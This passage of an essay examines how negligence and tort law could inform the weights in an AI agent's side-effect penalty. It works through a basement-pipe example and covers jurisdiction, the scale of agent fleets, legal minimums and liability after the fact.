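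The argument from legitimacy is weaker for negligence than for most statutes. Judges made most of the rules on duty, sometimes by a single vote, as in *Palsgraf* and *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Legislatures can override these rules, as Parliament did with those on trespassers. But no court or legislature has approved the number 0.42, or a loss of 500 for a scalding. A designer who chooses those numbers cannot claim the law's authority for them and should publish them so that others can object.

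Laws that cover AI directly also give the argument only limited support. Kolt and colleagues cite recent statutes in California and New York that mention the risk of an AI model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These are all intentional crimes, so they don't cover an agent that opens a valve without looking.

### Jurisdictions disagree

The first difficulty in using law is choosing whose law to use. According to Kolt and colleagues, the options include the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user lives, and where the people it affects live. In the basement example, these could be four different places.

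The disagreement often doesn't change the agent's choice. In the original case, where both a sleeper and a thief may be present, the agent checks if their weights total more than 0.42. It makes the same choice under a law that protects the sleeper fully and ignores the thief as under one that protects both. The agent drains at once only if the law gives almost no weight to either, as the House of Lords did in *Addie*.

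For physical safety, a designer could therefore use the most protective rule from any place connected with the job. In the basement example, the agent loses at most 2 this way, the amount it gives up to make the check. This fails when two people's safety conflicts, because a rule that protects an intruder from force may leave a resident with less protection. It also works badly for financial losses, because protecting one business more can limit another's ability to compete. In those cases the designer has to choose a jurisdiction, and the most sensible default is the place where the harm would happen, because the people there had some say in its laws.

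### Tort law grew out of lawsuits between people

Step 3 drops the limits on economic loss that exist only because courts order compensation, but other differences between people and AI agents are harder to remove.

One is scale. A caretaker might drain a few flooded pipes in a career and never find anyone in a basement. Suppose the same agent manages 10,000 buildings and each has one flooded pipe a year. If it never checks the basements, it will open the valve while about 100 sleepers and 100 thieves are inside each year. If it always checks, it will still miss about four of each, perhaps because its camera cannot pick out a person under a blanket. Kolt and colleagues point out that conduct that is harmless when people do it can be harmful when AI systems do it much faster or more often.

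A penalty can take scale into account because expected losses add up. A better camera that halved the number of missed people would reduce the expected loss by 0.2 per job, which would matter little to a landlord with one building. Across 10,000 buildings, it would reduce the expected loss by 2,000 a year. But the designer has to calculate this for the whole fleet, because an agent that considers one pipe at a time will never ask for a new camera.

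Another difference is that legislators often expect people to break rules occasionally and the authorities to overlook it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that refuses to exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. This is a serious problem for an agent that obeys every rule literally, but less so for one with a side-effect penalty. The penalty weighs losses, so the car would exceed the limit if the danger to the passenger was greater than the danger to other people on the road.

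*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to AI systems far more capable than people. The basement rule depends on a designer who can list the relevant people and check the agent's estimates. If an agent finds ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of, past cases will do little to help the designer make that list.

### Law sets a minimum

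Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. For example, negligence law imposes no duty to rescue strangers, and the small credit in step 5 goes beyond what the law requires.

The law's minimum may also be too low because it is based on what people can manage. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose the combined rate for draining pipes is one person in the water's path per 1,000 jobs. The agent's rate is about 1 in 50 if it never checks and 1 in 1,250 if it does, so it narrowly meets the standard only if it checks. The standard would become stricter as other systems improved.

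Juries may also require less care than the inequality does. In a study described in the workshop report, people judging whether someone was careless gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models had the same bias. If few caretakers look in the basement first, a jury might excuse one who did not. Courts have sometimes been stricter. Boeglin cites a 1932 decision that a tugboat without a radio was unreasonably equipped, although radios were not yet widespread in the industry. The combined rule is consistent with that decision because it compares 2 with 9.6 regardless of what other caretakers do.

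Doing better than the legal minimum sometimes requires a designer to value losses differently from courts. Damages usually include lost earnings, so an injury to a well-paid tenant can cost more than the same injury to an unemployed person sleeping in the basement. Kolt and colleagues warn that law can reflect existing inequalities and that AI systems might magnify them. A designer should use the same figure for the same injury, whoever suffers it.

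Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) go further in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. They suggest that a designer could favour people who are badly off by giving larger weights to people or groups with lower expected returns. The sleeper would then probably count for more than the tenants. Tort law does not support this, since a defendant owes rich and poor plaintiffs the same care. A designer who wants such weights has to defend them on moral grounds.

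### Courts judge afterwards

Tort rules may be useful for planning even though courts apply them after an injury, with evidence that an agent lacks, because the prospect of a lawsuit is also meant to influence people beforehand. Boeglin compares sanctions to negative rewards that a designer can build into training.

Lawsuits alone may also protect people less well from AI agents than from human ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an argument by O'Keefe and others that agency law assumes human agents are themselves accountable for breaking the law, and that this accountability stops their principals from profiting by passing harm on to others. An AI agent has no such accountability. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

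The person who gave the instruction may escape liability as well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt and its user cannot foresee them all. A landlord who typed "fix the heating" could say he never expected the agent to open a valve in the dark. This argument will weaken as the risks of AI agents become better known. Some scholars at the workshop expected liability to give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims, and that insurance does not seem to have improved cybersecurity much.

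The penalty can make later judgments easier if the designer keeps records. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine three observable features of an AI system: its pursuit of goals in place of intent, its predictions in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of a standard of care. Courts would use these to trace fault to developers, deployers and users, without treating the system as a legal person. For the basement, the records would show the 1 in 100 estimate, the cost of the check and the weight on each person. A court could ask whether the landlord's company had any basis for those figures.

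A court can also notice something that a designer overlooked, as the House of Lords did with blind pedestrians in *Haley*, and the injured person has a strong reason to point it out. An agent with a fixed penalty repeats the same mistake in every building. Kolt and colleagues insist that legal alignment is no substitute for liability, and this is one practical reason why. If the camera misses a man under a blanket and the water scalds him, the company gets a bill and learns of the mistake from his claim, and the designer should then correct the estimate for the other 9,999 basements.
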